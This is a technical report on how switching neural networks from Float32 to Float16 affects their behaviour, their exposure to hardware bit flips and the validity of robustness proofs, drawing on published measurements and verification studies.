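# Float16 and Float32 inference in safety-critical neural networks: how lower precision changes behaviour and vulnerability to faults

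## Float32, Float16 and the hardware faults that reach a network

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training sets its weights, often many millions of them. During inference, the trained network combines these weights with a new input, such as a camera frame or a medical scan, to produce an output. The computer stores the weights and all the intermediate results as bits. Many teams train and validate a network with 32 bits per number and then deploy it with 16.

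Switching from Float32 to Float16 rounds every number more coarsely, so the deployed network differs slightly from the one that passed validation, even on hardware that works perfectly. It also changes what each bit represents, and therefore how much damage a hardware fault does when it flips a bit. These effects matter little in a photo app, but in a car, an aircraft or a medical device, someone has to decide whether evidence gathered in one format is still valid for the other.

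### How bits encode a number

Floating-point formats are a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of exponent bits gives a power of two, and the remaining fraction bits place the number between that power of two and the next. For ordinary values the rule is:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent field − bias) × (1 + fraction field / 2^F)

Here F is the number of fraction bits. The bias, a fixed offset that allows negative exponents, is 15 in Float16 and 127 in Float32 and bfloat16. For example, the Float16 pattern 0 10000 1001001000 has a positive sign. Its exponent field holds 16, so the exponent is 16 − 15 = 1. Its fraction field holds 584, so the number is 2 × (1 + 584/1,024) = 3.140625, the closest Float16 value to π.

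Two exponent codes have special meanings. An exponent of all zeros marks zero and the subnormal numbers, which are tiny values that lose precision as they shrink. An exponent of all ones marks infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation such as zero times infinity).

| Format | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | Largest finite value | Smallest normal value | Gap just above 1 | Nearest value to 1/3 |
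|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 0.00000012 | 0.33333334 |
| Float16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 0.00098 | 0.33325 |
| bfloat16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 0.0078 | 0.33398 |

The exponent bits set the range of a format, and the fraction bits set the spacing between numbers, which doubles at every power of two. Float16 numbers are about 0.001 apart just above 1, exactly 1 apart between 1,024 and 2,048, and 32 apart near the top of the range. Under the usual rounding rule, values of 65,520 or more become infinity. bfloat16 is in effect a Float32 number with its last 16 bits cut off, so it has the same range but much less precision.

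The most significant exponent bit is zero for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude. Most trained weights are well below 2, so a fault that sets this bit can turn a small weight into a huge one.

### Why deployments use 16 bits

Halving the width of each number halves the memory a network needs and the traffic between memory and processor. It also lets a vector instruction process twice as many numbers at once. In *Half precision inference doubles on device inference performance*, Dukhan and Barchard (2023) reported close to twice the speed on Arm processors across a wide range of networks. Google Assistant, Google Meet and YouTube were already using the method by then.

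Lower precision reduces circuitry more than it reduces memory. A multiplier for numbers with M fraction bits needs a grid of (M+1) × (M+1) full adders, the small circuits that add single bits. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019) gives the totals as 576 for Float32, 121 for Float16 and 64 for bfloat16. Dean adds that deep learning depends more on range than on precision, which is the argument for bfloat16. Lower precision also saves energy. *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (2024) reports that one multiplication plus one addition uses 4.6 picojoules in Float32 and 1.5 in Float16. The absolute values depend on the chip, but a threefold difference matters in a vehicle with a fixed power budget and a deadline for every frame.

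### What "Float16 inference" can mean

The phrase covers at least three arrangements, and the label "FP16" on a test result does not settle which one ran.

In the lightest use of Float16, only the stored weights have 16 bits. Google's *Post-training float16 quantization*, a guide to its LiteRT software for running networks on devices, describes a converter that rounds the weights to Float16, which halves the file size. On a CPU, the software expands the weights back to Float32 before the first inference and does all its arithmetic in Float32, so the only loss of precision comes from rounding the weights once.

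Another arrangement does the arithmetic itself in 16 bits, so every intermediate result is rounded too. Dukhan and Barchard's software does this on processors with native Float16 instructions and silently uses Float32 on others, so the same model file can give Float16 results on a new phone and Float32 results on an old one. Developers can also force the software to emulate Float16 on desktop processors by calculating each step in Float32 and then rounding the result. Dukhan and Barchard warn that this emulation does not match native Float16 bit for bit, so a desktop test only approximates how the product's chip will behave.

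The third arrangement feeds 16-bit numbers into the multipliers but keeps the running total in 32 bits. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying long lists of pairs and adding up the products, and a 16-bit total can stop growing partway through. Between 2,048 and 4,096 the spacing in Float16 is 2, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding up 4,096 ones in sequence gives 2,048, while a Float32 total gives the correct 4,096. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the manual for a widely used machine-learning library, describes 32-bit totals as typical for half-precision matrix multiplication. But on some graphics processors (GPUs), especially recent ones, the library lets a few intermediate sums drop to 16 bits for speed unless a setting turns this off. The lower precision can produce infinity even when the correct result would fit in 16 bits.

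Even when all of this is fixed, results can still depend on the chip. No public standard sets how a GPU's matrix units must round or in what order they must add, and vendors do not publish what theirs do. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, inferred the behaviour of ten GPU architectures from NVIDIA and AMD by feeding them specially built inputs. They needed nine different algorithms to reproduce the results, and checked each instruction against the hardware on more than a million sets of random inputs. One AMD generation, CDNA2, replaces subnormal 16-bit inputs with zero. On the CDNA2-based MI200 cards, PyTorch works around this by default in the backward pass of training but not in the forward pass, the only pass that inference uses, so Float16 inputs smaller than 0.000061 in magnitude become zero during inference. CDNA2's successor rounds asymmetrically, which can push errors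 in one direction.

"Float32" is also an imprecise label. On NVIDIA GPUs from the Ampere generation onward, PyTorch by default runs convolutions, the main operation in most vision networks, in a mode that uses only the first 10 fraction bits of each input. This gives the inputs Float16's precision with Float32's range. A team that compares its Float16 network with such a baseline may underestimate the effect of switching from full Float32, because the convolution inputs have the same precision in both networks.

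These details also affect which number format a fault corrupts. With 16-bit storage and 32-bit arithmetic, the copy of the weights in working memory has already been expanded, so a fault there flips a bit of a Float32 number, even though the network is described as Float16. With 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit total, a fault can corrupt either a Float16 weight or the Float32 total. On NVIDIA's Volta GPUs, one fault in a register, a small store inside the processor that holds numbers in use, can spoil two Float16 results. An ordinary core on these GPUs can compute two such results at once and put both in a single 32-bit register, as Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*.

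### Where faults come from

Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of neutrons, about 13 of which reach each square centimetre per hour at sea level. Occasionally a neutron hits a chip and releases enough charge to flip a memory cell, or to send a brief pulse through a logic circuit that a register then stores as data. Engineers call this a soft error because the bit is wrong but the hardware is usually undamaged.

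Aviation takes such hardware faults seriously. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down without any command, and 22 people had minor injuries. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, according to *Single Event Upset*, an account by SIDC, the Belgian space-weather centre. SIDC doubts that solar radiation was responsible, because no solar particle storm was under way that day, which makes an ordinary cosmic ray the likelier cause.

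Airbus inferred the bit flip by ruling out every other scenario on a test simulator, and nobody observed it directly. The US investigation was still open in May 2026, when the safety engineer Daniels (2026) reviewed the case in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*. The computer ran conventional flight-control software with no neural network, but the case is instructive for networks because the remedy was to go back to the previous software release. If the diagnosis is right, a software update had made the aircraft vulnerable to a kind of fault that the earlier release tolerated. Daniels suspects that the update added a function that the computer's other channels did not cross-check.

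Radiation also varies greatly with place and time. Two weeks after the JetBlue flight, a solar storm raised dose rates at cruising altitude to nearly ten times their normal level. SIDC cites an expert estimate that upsets in aircraft memory could have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte at the peak. A network of 20 million weights takes up 40 megabytes in Float16, so at that rate it would have two or three bit flips an hour in its weights without error correction.

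Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues list ageing and variations in manufacturing, temperature and voltage as sources of faults besides particles, though they say radiation dominates the error rates of commercial devices. Designers lower the supply voltage to save power, but this makes memory cells easier to disturb. Transistors slow down with age, until a signal arrives too late for the clock tick that should have captured it. Such faults tend to recur in the same place. An attacker can also flip bits deliberately, for instance by reading certain rows of memory so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge. Statistics on random faults are little help in predicting the effects of an attack, because the attacker may be able to target the most damaging bit.

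How long a bit flip affects a network depends on where it occurs. Software usually loads the weights once and reuses them for every input, so a flipped weight stays wrong until something corrects or reloads it. A driving network that runs 20 times a second would use the faulty weight in 72,000 inferences an hour. A flip in a register corrupts only the calculation in progress, unless the network carries information from one frame to the next, in which case the error can persist.

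### From a flipped bit to a missed pedestrian

Suppose a car's camera captures one pedestrian at a crossing, and a fault-free network draws a box around the person with 91% confidence. Now suppose a bit flips somewhere in the calculation.

A hardware fault may have no effect on the output, because the program never used the corrupted value or a later step removed the difference. This is a masked fault. The fault may also make the program crash or hang, which is a detected failure. The car loses its detector for a while, but a watchdog timer can detect that the program has stopped responding and restart it.

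The remaining possibility is silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally but gives a wrong output with no sign of error. Many such errors are harmless. If the confidence drops to 90% or the box shifts by a pixel, the network still detects the pedestrian, and Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues class the error as tolerable. If the box disappears, or a second pedestrian appears on an empty stretch of road, the error is critical. Errors are judged against the network's own fault-free output, so a pedestrian it would have missed anyway is not counted. Not every critical error leads to an accident, since a box that goes missing for a twentieth of a second may not change how the car drives, but a much longer absence is more serious.

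Engineers express the frequency of such events as a FIT rate (failures in time), the expected number of failures per billion hours of operation. A part rated at 100 FIT fails on average once in ten million hours. A million cars, each with one such part and driven two hours a day, would have 73 failures a year. To measure the rate for neutrons, researchers put a chip in a beam, divide the number of errors by the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre, and multiply by the natural flux. Ten errors after 100 billion neutrons per square centimetre would give 1.3 FIT at sea level, and the rate would be much higher at cruising altitude. A FIT figure is hard to interpret without knowing which outcome it counts, because a chip can have one rate for crashes, another for all silent corruption and a third for critical errors alone.

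The standard defence for memory is ECC (error-correcting code). The hardware stores a few check bits with each word, and each check bit records whether a particular group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the processor reads the word, the hardware recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A single flipped bit changes a combination of check bits unique to that bit, so the hardware can find it and flip it back. If two bits in the same word flip, the hardware can detect the error but not locate it. The usual response is to stop the program, which turns a possible silent corruption into a detected failure. There are no guarantees for three or more flips. The code works the same way whether a 64-bit word holds two Float32 weights or four Float16 weights.

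ECC protects different parts of different chips. On the two data-centre GPUs that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested, it covers the registers, shared memory and caches. Airliners typically have ECC memory too, but according to Daniels it does not protect against upsets in the processor's cache and registers, and aircraft designers rely mainly on redundant computers. ECC also cannot catch arithmetic errors, because it checks only stored data. If a particle disturbs a multiplier, the wrong product goes into memory with valid check bits.

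## Checking a converted network when nothing is broken

Before a team can tell how a fault affects a Float16 network, it has to know how the conversion from Float32 changed the network's behaviour. To find out, the team runs the validated Float32 network and its Float16 version on the same inputs, on fault-free hardware, and compares the outputs. Much of this comparison needs no labelled data, because the reference is the Float32 network's output, whether or not it is correct.

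### Setting up the comparison

The converted network and its reference must come from the same trained weights. Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, tested networks that identify birds of prey near wind turbines, and warns against using a reference from a different training run. Two runs of one architecture disagree on some inputs even at the same precision, and those disagreements would look like effects of the conversion. The inputs must match too. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, found that resizing and cropping images differently changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the effect of converting the network to 8-bit integers.

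The test setup should also show no difference where none exists. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) ran the Float32 reference twice and got identical bits, then varied the batch size, the number of threads and the library version without changing any decisions. It is also worth confirming which hardware ran the network. In one of Shin's setups, the software offered TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for compiling a network for a particular GPU, but the network ran on the CPU because a library file was missing. A Float16 test on such a setup could pass without using the GPU's arithmetic.

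*FieldRT* (2026), which describes a detector that finds objects in laser scans, gives a usable order for comparing the original and converted networks. The first step is to check the outputs for infinities and NaNs, because error statistics are meaningless if there are any. The second is to measure the largest and average differences between the raw outputs, and the share of positions on the output map where both versions favour the same class. The last is to run both versions on the whole test set, using the same software to turn raw outputs into boxes. A build that has not completed the test set on real inputs counts as "pending", even if it has run without trouble in short trials.

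### How the numbers drift apart

Rounding to Float16 changes an ordinary weight by at most one part in 2,048. For example, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.099976. The relative error grows for weights below 0.000061, and those below about 0.00000003 become zero.

Losing tiny values is often harmless because they would have added almost nothing. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) reports a negligible loss of forecasting skill in one model even though up to 24% of its attention weights, which set how much each part of the input counts, fell below 0.000061. Losing a tiny value is more dangerous when a later step divides by it. Designers often add a tiny constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.00000001 rounds to zero in Float16.

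The converter described in ONNX Runtime's *Create Float16 and Mixed Precision Models* raises positive constants below 0.0000001 to that value by default. It also reduces constants above 10,000 to 10,000, although Float16 could hold many of them. The converter needs no sample data, so it cannot measure how large the activations (intermediate results) will become. NVIDIA's *modelopt.onnx.autocast.convert* limits activations to 512 by default and accepts sample inputs for checking them against that limit. It keeps operations that exceed the limit in Float32.

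Even if every weight and activation fits within Float16's range, the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000, 0.2 and −1,000. Float16 numbers near 1,000 are 0.5 apart, so 1,000 + 0.2 rounds back to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives about 0.2. Float32 gives about 0.2 in either order. The programmer rarely chooses the order. TensorRT times several versions of each operation and keeps the fastest, so two builds of the same network can differ. Nishikawa found that the choice between Float16 and Float32 for a given part can also vary from build to build.

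Longer sums leave more room for error. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, start from a classical worst-case bound on the relative error that n roundings can build up:

nu / (1 − nu), valid only if nu < 1

Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 1/2,048 in Float16. For 1,024 operations the bound is 100%, and from 2,048 operations it gives no limit on the error. In Float32 the bound for 1,024 operations is 0.006%. Rounding errors usually cancel in part, and if they are independent and average zero, the total error grows roughly with √n instead. For 1,024 Float16 operations it then stays below about 5% with a probability of at least 97%. These Float16 figures assume that the running total is also in Float16. Keeping the total in Float32 removes most of the problem.

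### Overflow in deployed vision models

Overflow is the most damaging conversion failure, and it can be hard to notice. Nishikawa's largest networks were vision transformers, which use attention layers to relate every part of an image to every other part. They ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for use inside machines. In one of these networks, DINOv2-L, activations peaked at 87 in blocks 18 to 20 but reached 356,409 in the last three blocks and the output layer, more than five times the Float16 limit.

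The Float16 engine still built and ran, but it gave the same set of scores to 1,881 of the 1,882 test images. Accuracy fell to 12%, worse than guessing at random among the six species. The engine took 8.0 milliseconds per image, half the Float32 engine's 16.0, so it would have looked better in a speed test.

Nishikawa fixed this by splitting the network into five parts and running only the last in Float32. At the same image size, this version took 8.7 milliseconds and agreed with the Float32 reference on 99.79% of images. A related network, DINOv3-L, had to stay entirely in Float32. Nishikawa recommends checking that the output changes when the input does, and measuring the largest activation inside each part, since extreme values may not appear at the boundaries between parts. The size of the engine file can also indicate which precision a part uses, because a part takes up about twice as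 much space in Float32 as in Float16.

The detector in *FieldRT* failed more visibly. Its unrestricted Float16 engine compiled for a larger Jetson computer but produced infinities or NaNs on scans from the simulated test set. The Float32 versions gave finite outputs on the same scans, so the team deployed Float32. Some chips would have made this failure harder to see. According to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), Apple's Float16 processor never outputs a NaN. It converts an incoming NaN to infinity, and a sigmoid, which many detectors use to produce a confidence score, turns that infinity into 1.0, so a corrupted value could come out as a detection with full confidence.

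A network can also fail without overflowing. TensorRT normally recognises attention layers and adds up their results in Float32. *Detect Anything in Real Time* (2026) describes a large vision transformer in which TensorRT failed to recognise these layers and used plain Float16 multiplications, whose rounding errors built up over 32 blocks. The network's features had a cosine similarity of 0.058 to the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Rewriting the attention layers in a form that TensorRT recognised solved the problem.

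Similar problems occur in depth estimators, which output distances instead of classes. *Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (2026) reports that several Float16 engines differed from Float32 by 0.10% to 0.25%, but one differed by 17.5%. Two other networks gave wrong results because TensorRT merged operations incorrectly. Marking every intermediate result as an output for inspection made the engines correct. An engine built for inspection may therefore behave differently from the one that ships, so the final comparison has to use the shipped engine.

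The headroom a network needs depends on how unusual its inputs can get. In the five weather models, the largest activations were 38 to 544 times smaller than the Float16 limit. In one model they grew almost fivefold after the sixth day of the forecast, probably because its state had drifted outside the range seen in training. The same could happen in a driving network given a scene unlike its training data, so measuring activations on ordinary scenes is not enough.

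Choosing which parts to keep in Float32 also requires caution. In *Neural Network Precision Tuning Using Stochastic Arithmetic*, Ferro, Graillat and colleagues (2022) found that around half the neurons in a small digit classifier could use Float16 weights even under the strictest accuracy requirement, but which neurons could do so depended on the input.

### When rounding cannot change the decision

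Most rounding errors are too small to matter because the leading class is well ahead. Yun, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Power of Pure 16-bit Floating-Point Neural Networks*, made this precise. Let Γ be the gap between the Float32 network's top two scores, and δ the largest difference between the two networks' scores for any class. At worst, the leading score drops by δ and the runner-up rises by δ. The decision therefore cannot change if

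Γ > 2δ

Suppose the Float32 network scores an object 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.05 for background, so the top two scores are 0.15 apart. If conversion to Float16 changes no score by more than 0.07, the pedestrian score will be at least 0.48 and the cyclist score at most 0.47, so the network will still choose pedestrian. If scores can change by 0.08, they could become 0.47 and 0.48, and the network would choose cyclist. The errors might also leave the decision unchanged, but that is no longer guaranteed.

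The paper is inconsistent about the exact condition. Its prose requires a gap greater than twice the error, while its formal lemma also allows a gap of exactly twice the error. The lemma's weaker condition is not quite enough. With an error of 0.075, scores of 0.40 and 0.55 can both become 0.475, and the decision then depends on how the software breaks ties. Such ties can happen in practice because Float16 values between 0.25 and 0.5 are 0.00024 apart, so two close scores can round to the same number.

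Many safety functions compare a single score with a cutoff. For the decision to stay the same, the score must be more than δ from the cutoff, not 2δ. The detector in *FieldRT* discards boxes that score below 0.30, so an error just over 0.001 can make it discard a box that scores 0.301.

A team can measure the error δ for a given input only by running both networks, which already shows whether the decision changed. For new inputs, the argument needs a formally guaranteed bound on δ in advance. Without one, the team can still use the largest error seen in testing to identify inputs whose gap is small enough that the decision might change.

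Averages are a poor substitute for such a bound. In Yun and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, after the longest training run, the average gap was 0.991 and the average error was 0.003, but the largest error was 0.995. These errors probably overstate the effect of conversion, because the team trained the 16-bit and 32-bit networks separately, so the errors also reflect differences in what the two networks learned.

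### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Converting a network from Float32 to Float16 usually barely changes its average accuracy. In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) measured four networks on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, before testing their defence against faults. ResNet18 scored 69.76% in Float32 and 69.75% in Float16, and DenseNet169 scored 75.59% and 75.6%. ResNet50 and AlexNet scored the same in both formats. This was the mildest kind of conversion, since only the weights were in Float16 and all arithmetic stayed in Float32. But full Float16 engines can do as well. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) reports that one lost no accuracy on 1,882 images.

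Comparing accuracy before and after a conversion shows only the net change in correct answers. New errors offset corrected ones, and changes from one wrong answer to another have no effect, so accuracy can stay the same even when many decisions change. Rane found that an 8-bit version of ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but about 320 of 7,854 decisions had changed, roughly 100 of them from one wrong class to another.

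Float16 changes far fewer decisions than 8-bit conversion in most networks, but there are exceptions:

| Network | Source | Test inputs | Decisions changed in Float16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | Rane | 7,854 images | 0.33% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Rane | 7,854 images | 0.25% |
| DeiT tiny | Rane | 7,854 images | 0.14% |
| ResNet-50 | Rane | 7,854 images | 0.13% |
| DistilBERT (text) | Rane | 1,938 sentences | 0% |
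| Three convolutional networks | Nishikawa | 1,882 images | 0–1.1% |
| ViT-S/16, 112-pixel images | Nishikawa | 1,882 images | 9.35% |
| ViT-S/16, 224-pixel images | Nishikawa | 1,882 images | 13.92% |

Rane's controls make the small numbers credible. All 34 strict Float32 conversions reproduced every decision of the original networks. TensorRT's default "Float32" setting allows the reduced-precision mode that PyTorch uses for convolutions, and it changed up to nine decisions per network.

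For ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, a Float32 engine on the same device agreed with the reference on 99.95% of images, so the Float16 build caused the disagreement. In this case the problem was visible in accuracy, which fell from 93.57% to 88.01% at 224 pixels, averaged over 30 training runs. At 16 pixels, however, the same architecture agreed with its reference on 99.73% of images, so a check at one image size would have been a poor guide to behaviour at another.

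### Which changed decisions matter

A safety check has to count each changed decision, because detecting a pedestrian the original network missed does not make up for missing one it caught. It should also separate missed objects from invented ones, since a car may respond to them very differently. If MobileNetV3's rate of 0.33% carried over to a camera running at 20 frames a second, the result would change in about 240 frames an hour. Consecutive frames look alike, so these changes would probably cluster, and an object could be missed for several frames in a row.

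The margin argument implies that checks should focus on inputs whose top two scores are close, and measurements support this when the conversion is sound. Rane tested an 8-bit version of DeiT tiny that kept its accuracy and found that 84% of the changed decisions were in the tenth of images with the smallest gap between those scores. When an 8-bit conversion damaged a network badly, confident decisions changed too. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that Float16 and bfloat16 versions of language models gave different outputs for 59% to 70% of prompts, mostly because of a few steps at which the top two candidates were almost level. Each word a language model chooses becomes part of its next input, so one changed choice can alter everything after it. A driving network that carries information between frames has a similar weakness.

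Rane proposes a quick test based on this pattern, which takes the 200 training inputs with the smallest gaps in the original network and flags any conversion that changes any of those decisions. The test flagged all 40 image-network conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full evaluation set, and none of the exact Float32 conversions. However, all of Rane's Float16 engines changed less than 0.5% of decisions, so this result does not show that the test reliably catches the smaller changes typical of Float16. The test is better used alongside the full comparison than in place of it.

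Rare scenes need their own test sets. A child behind a parked car at night may appear in so little of the test data that even a serious change there hardly affects the total. The network has also seen few such scenes in training, which makes small gaps more likely. Small samples also give weak assurance. With no changed decisions among 7,854 images, Rane could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of changes was below 0.04%. The same result on the 52 real-world scans in *FieldRT*'s test set would only put it below 5.6%.

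Disagreement between devices matters most in vehicles that use redundant computers and compare their answers. Shin, of the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, ran one ResNet-50 file on five pairs of devices. In Float32, every pair agreed on all 1,000 images. In 8-bit form, pairs whose devices used different integer routines agreed on only 958 to 965 images, although accuracy held up. Shin did not test Float16, but GPU generations differ in how they round and add 16-bit inputs, so a designer cannot assume that two different computers will agree in Float16 as Shin's devices did in Float32. A monitor that treats every disagreement as a fault could raise false alarms, but loosening its limits could make it miss a real fault.

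## Whether a robustness proof still holds in Float16

Tests show whether a converted network agrees with the original on the tested inputs. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the network keeps its decision across a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. But most verification tools model the network as computing with exact real numbers, which no chip does. Whether such a proof covers the program in the car depends heavily on the number format.

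### What a robustness proof guarantees

A robustness proof starts from one input, such as a particular image, and establishes that no other input within a stated distance changes the decision. For a network N, an input x and a distance ε:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, N chooses the same class for x′ as for x

Some proofs measure distance by the largest change in any one pixel, while others use Euclidean distance, which combines the changes in all pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 pixels of a small image to change by about 0.011 each. The proof covers every image within that distance, but it does not show that the decision is right, so a network can be provably robust and still mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist.

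A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input, and complete if it certifies every robust input. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so an input they fail to certify may still be robust.

### Why a proof about exact arithmetic can fail

SoftSign, which some networks apply to each neuron's output, divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic, its value never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fall in Float32, where the result is 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for x = 15.000003. A proof that relied on SoftSign never falling would therefore be wrong for the Float32 program, even if it was correct for the mathematical function.

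The verifier's own calculations also introduce rounding errors. Many verifiers account for these by replacing each number with an interval and rounding its lower end down and its upper end up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call this theoretical soundness. They argue that no verifier they know of achieves practical soundness, which requires the interval to contain whatever the deployed program computes.

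They prove that an interval calculation covers the program's result if it uses the same number format as the program and adds in the same order. If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a 64-bit program adds 512 ones, then adds 2^53, then subtracts 2^53. From left to right, the answer is 512. If the program starts with 2^53 instead, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the answer is 0. A verifier that works from left to right gets an interval containing only 512, so it misses the 0 that the program can also produce.

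In Float16 the number 2,048 is enough to have the same effect, and activations can reach that size in ordinary networks.

A verifier could search for the order of addition that gives the most extreme result, but Szász and colleagues show that obvious choices, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give that result. They suspect the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method would solve large cases in a reasonable time.

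### Networks built to deceive a verifier

To show that the gap has practical consequences, Szász and colleagues modified a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added neurons whose output depends on the arithmetic used. For instance, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in Float32 and 1 in a 64-bit format. This output switches the network between normal and wrong answers.

One version scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit, and another did the reverse. The scores of other versions depended on the order of additions, which the team varied by switching between two software libraries, a CPU and a GPU, and batches of one and ten images. With PyTorch on a GPU, one of these versions scored 0.11% on single images and 98.11% in batches of ten.

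The team then ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations missed the network whose behaviour depended on precision. Running the verifier in 64-bit arithmetic did not help, because the bad behaviour appeared only in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten caught the easiest of the three order-dependent networks, and four caught the second. None caught the hardest, but that network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the team tried.

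These experiments compared Float32 with Float64 and did not test Float16. The reasoning also applies to Float16, but the accuracy figures come from deliberately sabotaged networks, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary network would fail.

### How large the gap is in ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates in three ordinary image classifiers. The tool that produced the certificates does its own calculations exactly and has been formally verified, so any failure had to come from rounding in the network. Murray found 30 failures for each network, but they occurred only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in Float32, compared with about 0.0004 to 0.009 in Float16.

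The difference is roughly what you would expect from the formats, since one Float16 rounding can be 8,192 times as large as one in Float32. It also matters in practice. The smallest change a camera can record, one pixel changing by one of its 256 brightness levels, is a distance of about 0.004. The largest Float16 failures were more than twice that distance, while the Float32 failures were far below it.

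Developers usually want proofs for greater distances, 0.141 to 0.3 in these networks. At those distances, Murray searched around every certified test image for another valid image that would change the Float32 decision, and found none. This is reassuring about Float32, though the search could have missed cases. Murray did not repeat the search in Float16.

The result changed when Murray added large constants inside the networks and subtracted their effect at the end. These constants almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in Float32 they leave large rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two modified networks, at least 204 and 370 certificates were false, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the totals. A team that gets its weights from a supplier cannot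 rule out such a network by checking its accuracy and exact-arithmetic certificates.

An attacker who cannot change the weights may still be able to exploit rounding errors through the input. Szász and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration by Shanmugavelu and colleagues that reordering a network's operations can be enough to make it misclassify an input. Larger rounding errors increase this risk because they can change the classification of inputs further from the boundary between two classes.

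### One certificate, format by format

Murray's remedy is to subtract an allowance for rounding from the network's margin, the gap between the score of the chosen class and that of a rival. The starting point is a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. In exact arithmetic, a decision is safe within distance ε if the margin m is greater than Lε. A program that rounds has no such constant, because two inputs can be almost identical and still round to outputs a fixed amount apart. Murray therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds two error terms:

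m − Lε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

The program's margin at the original input may be wrong by up to E_centre. At another input within the distance, the program may differ from exact arithmetic by up to E_ball. The condition must hold for every rival class. A separate check must rule out overflow, because the error formulas do not apply once a value becomes infinite.

For a network with a single layer and no added constants, each error term is approximately:

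E = ((1 + u)^(n+1) − 1) × s × r

Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, n is the number of inputs, and r is the greatest possible length of the input vector. The value s is the length of the vector formed by adding the absolute values of the two classes' weights for each input. The full formula has another term for very small numbers, which is less than 0.0001 in the example below.

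Suppose such a network has 256 inputs and must choose between pedestrian and cyclist. The input vector has length 10, the margin is 1.5, the required distance is 0.3, and L and s are both 1. Then r is 10 for the first error term and 10.3 for the second. Applying Murray's formula gives:

| Arithmetic | Margin | Subtract for distance | Subtract for rounding | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 |
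| Float32 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 1.1997 |
| Float16 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.71 | −1.51 |
| bfloat16 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 35 | −33.8 |
| Float16 inputs, Float32 total | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.010 | 1.19 |

The certificate still holds easily in Float32, which raises the required margin only from 0.3 to 0.3003. In pure Float16 the margin would have to exceed 3.01. In bfloat16 no certificate is possible, because with these weights and this input the margin can never exceed 10, which is too small.

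A negative remainder means only that this method cannot guarantee robustness. The network may still be robust, because the formula, like the worst-case bound that Beuzeville and colleagues start from, does not account for errors that cancel.

The last row is the most encouraging for Float16. The product of two Float16 numbers fits exactly into Float32, so rounding happens only in the additions, at Float32's precision, and once more when the result is converted to Float16. Many GPUs work roughly like this, but Murray leaves this arrangement to future work. The figure in the table also assumes standard rounding, and Xie and colleagues found that GPU matrix units do not always follow it.

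### What the method achieves on real networks

In a deeper network, each layer can amplify the error it receives and then adds its own. Murray tested the method on six networks with five to twelve hidden layers and roughly 0.2 to 4.2 million weights. All were trained to be robust. The table gives the share of test inputs that the tool certified:

| Test set | Exact arithmetic | Float32, worst case | Float32, with measurements |
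|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
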